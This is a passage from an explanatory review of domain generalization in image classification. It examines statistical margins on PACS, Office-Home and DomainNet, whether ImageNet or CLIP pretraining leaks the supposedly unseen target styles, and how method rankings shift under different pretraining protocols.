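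| Sketch | 3,143 | 79.1 | ± 1.4 |
| Mean | | 85.7 | ± 0.7 |

The margin of error for the PACS average is about 0.73 points. This treats the images as independent, so near-duplicates would make the true margin wider. Repeating the experiment with new splits helps only a little, because every split draws on the same 9,991 images. The margin for Office-Home is about 0.8 points if the four domains are treated as equally large. The margin for DomainNet, which has far more images, is about 0.15 points.

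If two methods were tested on separate sets of images, the margin for the difference between them would be √2 times as large, or about 1.04 points on PACS. In practice, researchers test both on the same images, and an image that both methods get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. Let *b* be the fraction of images that only the first method gets right and *c* the fraction that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy on one domain is *b* − *c*, with a standard error of

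$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

CORAL's lead over ordinary training on PACS was 0.3 points in the first release, which is too small to be convincing, and 0.7 points in the published version, which is borderline. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 5% of the images in every PACS domain, the margin of error for the difference between their four-domain averages is about 0.5 points. At 10%, it is about 0.7 points.

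These margins cover only the choice of test images. Retraining the same method also changes the result, as the standard errors in DomainBed show. On PACS, the published standard errors are 0.3 points for CORAL and 0.2 for ordinary training, which are enough on their own to make CORAL's 0.7-point lead uncertain. On DomainNet, both kinds of error are small, so CORAL's 0.6-point lead is more credible, but it matters less in practice because both methods misclassify well over half of the images.

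### Was the comparison unfair to specialised methods?

A search of 20 combinations of settings missed some better networks on PACS. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100, accuracy with oracle selection rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. With training-domain validation it was 85.2%, no better than before, because accuracy on the source images didn't identify the better networks.

However, they ran this larger search only for ordinary training, which has few settings. DANN shares these and adds at least eight of its own, including the strength of its penalty and the size of its domain classifier. If 10% of all combinations work well, 20 random draws have an 88% chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 18% if only 1% work well. Random search therefore puts a method that works only within a narrow range of settings at a disadvantage, although the narrow range is also a real drawback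 for anyone who wants to use the method.

Some DomainNet results suggest that the settings were unfavourable. MMD, another method for making features alike across domains, scored 39.4% in the first release but 23.4% in the published version, with a standard error of 9.5 points. An error that large over three repetitions probably means that at least one of them failed almost completely. Many of the specialised methods are nearly equivalent to ordinary training when their penalty is close to zero, so a thorough search of the settings should rarely leave them so far behind.

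Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their negative result applies only to the setting they tested, and that better implementations might beat ordinary training. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, offer a more specific explanation. Methods such as CORAL minimize the sum of the classification loss *L* and a penalty. Sener and Koltun argue that the penalty can make features more stable across domains but also interfere with learning to classify. If the second effect is larger, accuracy falls on the sources and the target alike. They therefore minimize the penalty only among weights that already minimize the classification loss:

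$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta')$$

This is possible because a large network usually has many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. Their algorithm lets each update differ from the one in ordinary training, but the permitted difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the training step, so the penalty has most influence early on.

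On PACS under the DomainBed procedure, this change raised the accuracy of CORAL from 86.2% to 86.9% and of VREx from 84.9% to 86.4%. Fish, a method that encourages similar weight updates across domains, improved from 85.5% to 87.3%. On DomainNet, VREx rose from 33.6% to 41.8%, slightly above ordinary training, which fits the idea that the penalty had been preventing the network from learning the classes. CORAL and Fish each lost 0.1 points on DomainNet. Over all seven datasets, the best version averaged 68.2%, 1.6 points more than ordinary training.

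The approach assumes that one model can do well on both the sources and the target. This is reasonable for PACS but not for Colored MNIST, where the colour that predicts the label in training can indicate the wrong label in the test. The approach also needs a separate gradient for each domain in a batch, so training with three source domains can take up to three times as long.

### Improving ordinary training

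Some of the largest later gains came from changes that can be added to ordinary training, such as restyling the training images. Cappio Borlino and colleagues applied the same restyling to the baseline and four specialised methods, using ResNet-18 on PACS and their own training procedure rather than DomainBed's.

| Method | Original images (%) | With restyling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.50 | 84.32 |
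| Rotation (also predicts how far an image has been turned) | 80.64 | 83.75 |
| DG-MMLD (aligns features across automatically found groups) | 81.83 | 82.69 |
| Epi-FCR (trains parts of the network with poorly matched partners) | 81.50 | 82.15 |
| DDAIG (generates images that confuse a domain classifier) | 79.68 | 83.63 |

All four methods beat ordinary training on the original images, but none did with restyling. The specialised methods may have been teaching the network to ignore style, which the restyled images did better. Ordinary training with restyling also had the highest accuracy on Office-Home, though it gained only 1.4 points there.

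Averaging a network's weights also helped. Cha and colleagues tested one such method, SWAD, on ResNet-50 with the DomainBed procedure. They reported that it beat both ordinary training and the best earlier result on all three style datasets.

| Method | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| Best earlier result | 86.6 | 68.7 | 43.6 |
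| SWAD | 88.1 | 70.6 | 46.5 |
| SWAD with CORAL | 88.3 | 71.3 | 46.8 |

SWAD beats ordinary training by 2.6 points on PACS, 4.1 on Office-Home and 5.6 on DomainNet, well beyond the sampling error. It works somewhat like an ensemble, in which several networks classify each image together, but needs only one network at test time. It also makes model selection easier because it doesn't rely on a single training step. Cha and colleagues found that the accuracy of ordinary training on an unseen domain depends heavily on which step the researcher picks.

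SWAD's gain on DomainNet may be partly due to other differences in training. The scores for ordinary training are identical to those in the published DomainBed paper, so Cha and colleagues probably copied them. If they also changed the training schedule, any improvement from that change would be credited to SWAD. DomainBed went through the DomainNet images less than twice, which may be too little training for 345 classes.

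Adding CORAL to SWAD gained another 0.2 points on PACS, 0.7 on Office-Home and 0.3 on DomainNet. Without weight averaging, CORAL beat ordinary training by 0.7, 2.2 and 0.6 points. Aligning the domains therefore still seems to help a little, but at most half as much when combined with weight averaging.

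## How much had ImageNet already taught the models?

Almost every accuracy reported so far comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photos. In a PACS test on photos, the classifier is trained on PACS paintings, cartoons and sketches but no PACS photos. Its backbone, however, has already learned from ImageNet photos, including thousands labelled as guitars or breeds of dog. If the classifier then recognises a photo of a guitar, we can't tell how much it learned from the PACS images and how much from ImageNet.

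### Which classes are in ImageNet?

Most PACS classes have some counterpart in ImageNet, although ImageNet's categories are usually narrower.

| PACS class | Closest ImageNet categories | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | More than 100 breeds | Good |
| Elephant | African elephant, Indian elephant, tusker | Good |
| Guitar | Acoustic guitar, electric guitar | Good |
| Horse | Sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) | Partial |
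| House | Mobile home, boathouse, barn, palace | Partial |
| Person | Scuba diver, bridegroom, baseball player | Poor |
| Giraffe | None | None |

An ImageNet category can also help a model recognize a class it doesn't exactly match. *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All* (2022) pairs "horse" with "sorrel" but points out that zebras, which have a similar shape, may also improve a network's features for horses. In the first DomainBed release, ordinary training reached 97.8% on PACS photos. Even if every error involved a giraffe or a person, two classes with no exact match in ImageNet, the classifier would have labelled about 92% of the photos in those classes correctly, assuming they were of average size. High accuracy on photos therefore doesn't require an exact match with an ImageNet category.

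*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) matched 164 of DomainNet's 345 classes (48%) to 463 ImageNet categories. "Bird" alone covers 39 of them. In a rough comparison of class names, about 40 of Office-Home's 65 classes have clear ImageNet counterparts, such as backpack, hammer and refrigerator, but scissors, fork and toothbrush do not. *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) found matches for 16 of the 31 classes in the older Office-31, and used ImageNet's photos of those 16 categories as labelled training data for Office-31.

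Matching an ImageNet classifier's categories to the new classes and measuring its accuracy is a better test of whether a network can recognise the images than counting shared class names. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) gives the example of CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images. Sixty-one of its 100 classes cover ImageNet categories, but an ImageNet classifier does poorly on them because the resolution is so low.

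A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but never on DomainNet, could already recognise many of DomainNet's classes, though mostly in photos. Rusak and colleagues tested it on the 164 DomainNet classes that match ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 59.9% on photos, 34.9% on paintings, 24.0% on clip art, 18.0% on sketches, 10.4% on infographics and 0.8% on game drawings. It often labelled the style instead of the object, choosing "comic book" for clip art and paintings, "website" for infographics and "envelope" for sketches.

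### The gap between photos and drawings

In the same DomainBed results, ordinary training scored 78.0% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches, so its error rate was about ten times as high on drawings as on photos. Including the photo test raises the PACS average from 81.7% to 85.7%, although Li and colleagues considered it the least useful of the four tests. Pretraining on photos is another reason to give that test less weight.

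The gap between photos and sketches doesn't show how much ImageNet contributed, because sketches lack colour and texture and might be harder than photos for any network. Measuring the contribution requires experiments that change the pretraining or how much the classifier relies on it.

### Linear probing against fine-tuning

Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) that ImageNet pretraining leaks information about the target domain. Researchers have continued to pretrain on ImageNet since the first PACS experiments, even as they moved to larger networks, so that their results would be comparable.

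To test for leakage, Yu and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning. Linear probing depends heavily on pretrained features, while fine-tuning can adapt the whole network to the source domains. Fine-tuning should therefore do better if the source domains contain enough information to classify the target. If linear probing does as well or better, most of the accuracy probably came from pretraining.

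They used ordinary training with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels, and mostly followed DomainBed's protocol.

| Dataset | Target | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo | 97.7 | 97.4 | +0.3 |
| | Art painting | 71.8 | 86.1 | −14.3 |
| | Cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | −26.6 |
| | Sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | −31.2 |
| Office-Home | Art | 64.0 | 61.1 | +2.9 |
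| | Clipart | 50.3 | 51.1 | −0.8 |
| | Product | 77.7 | 73.9 | +3.8 |
| | Real-World | 79.7 | 75.7 | +4.0 |
| DomainNet | Real (photos) | 61.9 | 59.0 | +2.9 |
| | Painting | 41.8 | 45.9 | −4.1 |
| | Clipart | 42.1 | 62.0 | −19.9 |
| | Sketch | 31.9 | 50.5 | −18.6 |
| | Infograph | 14.5 | 19.0 | −4.5 |
| | Quickdraw | 3.4 | 12.6 | −9.2 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on five of the 14 targets, four of which consist of photos. Its lead on PACS photos was only about four images, but adapting the backbone to thousands of paintings, cartoons and sketches still brought no benefit on those photos. On PACS sketches, fine-tuning gained 31 points.

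Yu and colleagues also tried freezing the first one, two or three of the network's four blocks and fine-tuning the rest. Accuracy rose with the number of frozen blocks on the four targets they report: the PASCAL photos in VLCS, Art and Real-World in Office-Home, and the photos in DomainNet.

They then checked whether linear probing did better on targets that resembled ImageNet. Their measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained network computes from two sets of images. If the features have means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and covariance matrices *C*₁ and *C*₂, the distance is

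$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Yu and colleagues found distances from ImageNet of 104 for PACS photos, 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. Linear probing fell further behind fine-tuning at each step. In Office-Home, it lost only on Clipart, the domain furthest from ImageNet.

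The pattern doesn't hold across datasets. PACS photos are further from ImageNet (FID 104) than Office-Home's Clipart is (92), yet linear probing won on the photos and lost on the clip art. FID also depends on what the images show and how many there are, and PACS's seven classes can't match ImageNet's variety in any style. The distances are more useful for comparing domains within a dataset.

### Did the labels leak, or only the images?

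Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on ImageNet's photos without the labels, an approach called self-supervised pretraining. In MoCo, one such method, the network learns to give two altered versions of the same photo features that are similar to each other and different from those of other photos.

| Backbone and pretraining | Linear probing on Office-Home (%) | Fine-tuning on Office-Home (%) |
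|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer), labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Linear probing won with all three backbones pretrained with labels and lost with all the others. It also lost on every PACS, VLCS and DomainNet target when pretraining used no labels. The numbers printed for Terra Incognita are identical to those for VLCS, apparently because of a copying mistake. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining leaks less information and makes comparisons fairer.

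Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning wins simply because it can rearrange the features. SimCLR-v2 scored only 7.5% with linear probing and 53.8% after fine-tuning, so its features may have been useful but hard to use with a single new layer.

Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing had an advantage under large shifts. This advantage also appeared with MoCo-v2, which is pretrained without labels, but not with the original MoCo, whose features are weaker. Pretraining on unlabeled images can therefore be enough to give linear probing this advantage.

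Comparing linear probing with fine-tuning can also miss an effect of pretraining. The ViT-B/16 pretrained on labelled photos still scored lower on PACS photos with linear probing (88.6%) than with fine-tuning (98.6%). If linear probing scores higher, that is good evidence that most of the accuracy comes from pretraining, but it doesn't establish that ImageNet's labels were responsible.

A more direct test is to fine-tune networks pretrained with and without labels and compare their accuracy. On PACS, replacing labelled pretraining with MoCo-v2 lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 95.4% on photos and from 77.1% to 76.7% on sketches. The labels may therefore account for about 1.6 points of the 20-point gap between photos and sketches. On Office-Home, average accuracy fell much more, from 65.5% to 57.3%, possibly because the dataset has few images per class. The two kinds of pretraining also use different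 objectives, so the labels may not be the only cause of these differences.

The advantage that Yu and colleagues saw in self-supervised pretraining may not hold for newer backbones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probing results in image classification comparable to those of label-trained backbones. The model scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch.

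The choice of label-free pretraining can also greatly affect results on PACS. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tested a method that sorts images into known and new classes. With the same type of transformer, the method scored 73.3% starting from DINO and 87.7% starting from DINOv2.

### Training from scratch

The cleanest way to exclude ImageNet's influence is to start from random weights, but PACS is too small for this. Its three source domains together have at most 8,321 images. A ResNet-50 would have to learn more than 20 million weights from these images, including those that detect basic features such as edges. A low score might then reflect the shortage of data more than the change of style. Yu and colleagues consider only DomainNet and NICO++ large enough. NICO++ has 88,866 photos of 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and autumn.

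The table shows their DomainNet results for ordinary training with a ResNet-50. Some tests held out two domains at a time, leaving four as sources. Yu and colleagues presumably did the same when training from scratch, since it was part of their new protocol.

| Target | From scratch, 4 sources (%) | MoCo-v2, 4 sources (%) | MoCo-v2, 5 sources (%) | ImageNet labels, 5 sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
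| Real (photos) | 42.9 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Painting | 37.2 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Clipart | 53.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| Sketch | 40.8 | 46.6 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| Infograph | 12.5 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| Quickdraw | 12.8 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 41.5 |

On DomainNet, pretraining on ImageNet's photos without labels raised average accuracy by 6.0 points. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points on photos and 5.8 on sketches, but did not improve on game drawings. Adding the labels raised average accuracy by only another 1.1 points, and accuracy on photos by another 2.0. So for DomainNet, ImageNet's photos seem to matter much more than their labels.

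The gap between photos and sketches also shrank without pretraining. In tests that held out both domains together, models scored 8.2 points higher on photos than on sketches with MoCo-v2 pretraining, and 2.1 points higher when trained from scratch. This suggests that much of the gap on DomainNet comes from pretraining. The same may not be true of PACS, whose sketches are simpler and come from different collections.

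### Do the method rankings change?

Yu and colleagues propose changing DomainBed's protocol to use either self-supervised pretraining or none. They also propose testing each trained model on more than one target domain where the dataset has enough, because settings that suit one target by chance are less likely to suit several. In one DomainNet experiment, choosing settings by their accuracy on the target raised the average score by 0.82 points with a single target, but by 0.53 points when the same settings had to be used for three.

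Ten methods were tested under the new protocol on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++. The table gives the average accuracy of six of the methods, with their rank among all ten in brackets. Fishr is a method that makes the variation in gradients similar across domains.

| Method | ResNet-50, labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
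| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Ordinary training | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |

RSC moved from below ordinary training to second place, while Fishr and SagNet fell below ordinary training. Yu and colleagues argue that methods may have done well in the old rankings because they made better use of ImageNet rather than because they learned more from the source domains.

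Some of these changes are too small to support that conclusion. With MoCo-v3, the methods in second to ninth place are within 0.8 points of each other. SagNet's low rank with MoCo-v2 seems partly due to a mistake, because its four Office-Home scores average 61.2%, but the summary table gives 59.2%. Correcting this would move SagNet from ninth to seventh.

The experiments also differed in other ways. Most of the scores with labelled pretraining came from earlier work, and the new runs tried ten combinations of settings instead of 20. Yu and colleagues also changed the range of settings for MMD, because its training loss otherwise did not fall.

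Training from scratch changed the results more. On DomainNet, CORAL scored 31.3%, two points below ordinary training, although it had been 0.6 points ahead with labelled pretraining. SWAD still beat ordinary training, by 37.5% to 33.3%, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet. In Yu and colleagues' own results from scratch on NICO++, Mixup beat SWAD by 58.8% to 55.3%, although they say that SWAD ranks first in every comparison.

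They also measured how closely each ranking of the ten methods agreed with the ranking from training from scratch, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.26 for labelled pretraining, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. This only weakly favours self-supervised pretraining as a substitute for training from scratch, because with ten methods a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

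### The case for keeping pretraining

People who build image classifiers for practical use rarely start from random weights, so few of them need to know how a method performs without pretraining. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already warned that limiting modern techniques reduces the computation experiments need but makes them less realistic. A method that makes better use of pretrained features could be valuable even if it learns nothing more from the source domains, while one that helps only when training from scratch would be of little practical use.

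Yu and colleagues accept much of this. They say that anyone who simply wants the highest accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Their protocol is meant only to measure how well a training method generalizes from the source domains to the target, and a high score is a misleading measure of that if it would have been almost as high without the source data.

Pretraining on ImageNet can be realistic even when a benchmark overlaps with ImageNet more than a real task would. A hospital might start from an ImageNet network to classify tissue samples, but none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is a type of tumour. A test on photos of dogs and guitars could therefore overstate how much the same pretraining would help the hospital. Giving more weight to target domains unlike ImageNet, such as the PACS sketches, would reduce this problem without requiring anyone to train from scratch.

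Self-supervised pretraining now involves less of a compromise than it did in 2023. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) studies panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel in an image to an object or a background region. Under domain shift, a backbone pretrained with DINO scored 4.2 points higher than one pretrained on the labels of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 2.5 points higher than one pretrained on a larger labelled version of ImageNet. DINOv2 generalized best in a later comparison of several backbones and became the default for the remaining experiments, a choice made for accuracy rather than fairness. But DINOv2 learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so using it avoids the labels but doesn't ensure that the target style is new to the network.

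## Are these styles still unseen by models trained on web images?

ImageNet contains few drawings, so PACS sketches are an unfamiliar style for a network pretrained on it. Many newer backbones were pretrained on hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, where drawings and clip art are common. If a backbone was pretrained on sketches of dogs with the word "dog" in the caption, leaving sketches out of the source data doesn't make them new to it. Researchers call this domain contamination, meaning that the pretraining data includes the supposedly unseen style, even if it includes none of the test images. Sample contamination means that the pretraining data includes the test images themselves.

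### How CLIP learns from captions

The most common backbone of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Each training step uses a batch of *N* images with their captions. CLIP has to find the right caption for each image among all *N* captions, and the right image for each caption. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of image *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scaling factor, the loss is

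$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij})}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji})}\right]$$

Suppose a batch includes a photo captioned "our dog on the beach" and a drawing captioned "pencil sketch of a dog". To match each picture to its caption, CLIP must recognise the dog in both and tell the drawing from the photo. A caption that names the object in a sketch works much like a class label, so CLIP trains on something close to labelled data in the style that a PACS test holds out.

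OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training images, so researchers usually study LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. Its images were not sorted by style, so *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues) estimated how many were renditions, such as paintings, sketches and flat graphics. Of the 200 million images left after removing near-duplicates, the strict estimate was 7.9%, or about 16 million images, and the looser one was 13.9%. For ImageNet, the estimates were 0.4% and 1.2%. Even 16 million is almost 40 times the number of non-photographic images in DomainNet.

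In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a dataset of web images, for the closest matches to images from the test datasets and found some exact copies. Each held-out PACS domain also resembled its closest matches in LAION-400M more than it resembled the other PACS domains.

### Accuracy without training on the datasets

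An image-text model's zero-shot accuracy is its accuracy when it is given only the class names and has not been trained on the dataset. Teterwak and colleagues measured it for an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. Its image encoder is a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer that divides each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They then trained the same backbone on the other domains, both in the ordinary way and with CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that uses CLIP's text encoder to guide training and averages the new weights with the original ones.

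| Dataset | Target | Zero-shot (%) | Ordinary training (%) | CLIPood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo | 99.8 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| | Art painting | 97.8 | 83.0 | 98.2 |
| | Cartoon | 98.7 | 92.1 | 98.8 |
| | Sketch | 91.6 | 74.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean | 97.0 | 85.2 | 96.8 |
| Office-Home | Art | 83.4 | 69.2 | 87.9 |
| | Clipart | 73.2 | 63.9 | 77.8 |
| | Product | 92.4 | 83.9 | 94.1 |
| | Real-World | 92.6 | 83.1 | 93.6 |
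| | Mean | 85.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| DomainNet | Real (photos) | 85.7 | 68.5 | 85.9 |
| | Clipart | 74.9 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| | Painting | 68.7 | 55.7 | 72.6 |
| | Sketch | 66.0 | 59.3 | 70.7 |
| | Infograph | 49.6 | 27.4 | 52.9 |
| | Quickdraw | 12.7 | 19.0 | 21.2 |
| | Mean | 59.5 | 50.5 | 63.6 |

On all three datasets, CLIP without any training beat SWAD with an ImageNet backbone and several labelled domains, by between 9 and 15 points.

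Ordinary training made the model worse on every target except game drawings. Fine-tuning probably damaged features that already suited the target, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. The learning rate may have contributed, since it was five times the rate other researchers have used to fine-tune CLIP.

Game drawings are the clear exception to CLIP's success. Its zero-shot accuracy on them was 12.7%, and training on the other domains improved it. A smaller version of CLIP, which divides images into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, had a similar pattern. Its zero-shot accuracy was 80.5% on DomainNet's photos, 57.9% on its sketches and 12.1% on its game drawings, according to *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

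In a comparison that Teterwak and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, the highest averages were 97.2% on PACS, 88.3% on Office-Home and 63.6% on DomainNet. MIRO combined with weight averaging was best on PACS. CLIPood was best on DomainNet and tied for first on Office-Home with VL2V-SD, which trains an image model to imitate CLIP's image and text features. All the methods used the ViT-B/16 backbone, and larger backbones would probably score higher.

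These scores leave little room for improvement on PACS and Office-Home. Teterwak and colleagues also trained a model on 80% of the images in every domain, including the target, and tested it on the rest. It scored 97.2% on PACS, the same as the best domain generalization method, and 86.2% on Office-Home, two points below the best. It was clearly ahead only on DomainNet, where it scored 70.4%.

### Training CLIP without paintings or sketches

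A model might reach high zero-shot accuracy on sketches because its training data included sketches, or because the data included so many varied photos that the model learned to recognise shapes in any style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated these explanations by training CLIP on photos alone.

They first labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort other LAION images. They set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted into each category would be correct, which meant rejecting many suitable ones. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

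They also cleaned the test sets. In random samples of 1,000 images from each DomainNet domain, 101 of the supposed paintings, 134 of the infographics and none of the game drawings were natural images, while 111 of the supposed photos were renditions.

They then trained the smaller version of CLIP from scratch on several collections of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photo tests are DomainNet's photos and four sets based on ImageNet classes, and the rendition tests are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the other five DomainNet domains.

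| Training images | Photos (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 16 million photos with renditions lowered accuracy on photos by about one point and raised it on renditions by 24. Since the number of images stayed the same, the size of the dataset can't explain the gain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared models trained on natural images with models trained on random LAION images, using datasets of 4 to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, the models trained on natural images were about 40% as accurate as the others, and this ratio hardly changed with dataset size. The researchers concluded that training on more photos alone would not solve the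 problem.

The model still learned something about other styles from photos. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models that started with more photos needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best mixture is less certain because the paper's text recommends one to three photos per rendition, while a caption recommends one to three renditions per photo, though equal numbers would fit both.

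Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered the images by style but did not control which objects appeared in each collection, and they acknowledge that the objects probably differ. DomainNet has a class for dragons, for instance, which rarely appear in photos. A model trained on LAION-Natural might fail on a drawing of a dragon because its training images include too few dragons in any style. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because many of the test classes are common animals and household objects.

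Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet. They removed the images that were not clearly natural and trained ResNet-50s on the rest. These networks were about as accurate on renditions as networks trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. Experiments with ImageNet backbones therefore tested largely unseen styles, even though the networks had already learned many of the classes from ImageNet.

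### Does similarity or learning explain success?

A test image might be easy to classify because the pretraining data contains something very similar, or because the model learned to connect that kind of image with the right word. Teterwak and colleagues compared two scores, one for each explanation.

The score for similarity takes the features of a test image and finds the LAION-400M image whose features are closest. It is the cosine similarity between the two. The other, AlignmentScore, compares the test image *I* with a text *T* that names its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". With *f*_I as CLIP's image encoder and *f*_T as its text encoder, both before any fine-tuning, it is

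$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\,f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

The alignment hypothesis is that a method will succeed on a target image if and only if the image's AlignmentScore was high before the method was applied. Teterwak and colleagues grouped images by AlignmentScore and, separately, by similarity to the nearest LAION image, then measured accuracy after training on the source domains. Accuracy rose only slightly with similarity, but rose from almost zero to nearly perfect with AlignmentScore.

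They then used the score to split the test images. They discarded images scoring below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They put images scoring from 0.15 to 0.21 in a set called DomainBed-OOP, for "out of pretraining", and those above 0.21 in DomainBed-IP, for "in pretraining". In PACS, only 1,065 of the 9,686 remaining images went into DomainBed-OOP.

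| Method | PACS, IP / OOP (%) | Office-Home, IP / OOP (%) | DomainNet, IP / OOP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 98.5 / 81.4 | 88.9 / 48.1 | 74.9 / 26.3 |
| Ordinary training | 87.1 / 76.9 | 78.1 / 42.9 | 63.1 / 22.3 |
| SWAD | 94.6 / 79.1 | 84.8 / 49.9 | 72.3 / 28.6 |
| CLIPood | 97.7 / 87.2 | 90.9 / 63.9 | 78.9 / 33.9 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 98.1 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 60.0 | 78.2 / 33.1 |
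| Trained on all domains | 97.8 / 92.9 | 88.5 / 61.9 | 81.6 / 48.8 |

Every method did much worse on the poorly matched images. With MIRO and weight averaging, the gap between the two sets was 10 points on PACS, 31 on Office-Home and 45 on DomainNet. When Teterwak and colleagues split the images by similarity to the nearest LAION image instead, the gaps were only 2, 9 and 6 points.

They conclude that current methods mainly use what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features from the source domains. The table only partly supports this. CLIPood improved on zero-shot accuracy by 5.8, 15.8 and 7.6 points on the poorly matched images of PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but by at most 4 points on the well-matched ones. On Office-Home's poorly matched images, it even beat the model trained on all domains. The source images therefore taught the model something useful, mostly where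 pretraining had left room for improvement.

The same pattern appears in counts of individual PACS images. CLIPood corrected 70 of the zero-shot model's errors on the well-matched images but introduced 179 new ones. On the poorly matched images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

Teterwak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights. It scored only 7.6% on DomainNet, which they took as further evidence that the methods learn little from source data. Yu and colleagues got 33.3% from the same type of network without pretraining, so the lower score is probably due to too little training.

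### What a low AlignmentScore means

The low-scoring images in DomainBed-OOP ("out of pretraining") aren't necessarily of a kind that CLIP never saw, because a wrong label can also cause a low score. In samples that Teterwak and colleagues checked, 11% of DomainNet images and 12% of Office-Home images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20 had the wrong label. These images stayed in DomainBed-OOP, so even a perfect classifier could not reach 100% accuracy on it.

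Vague class names and crowded scenes also matter. The poorly matched images in Office-Home come mainly from two classes, "marker" and "toys". Others show the named object among many others, such as a bed in a child's decorated room. Scores tended to be lower when the object took up less of the picture.

The score also ignores the other classes. A classifier can label a dog correctly even when the image matches the word "dog" weakly, as long as it matches the other six class names in PACS less well. In PACS, a low score predicted failure only for sketches. Zero-shot accuracy was 37.7% on the poorly matched sketches but still about 96% on the poorly matched photos, paintings and cartoons.

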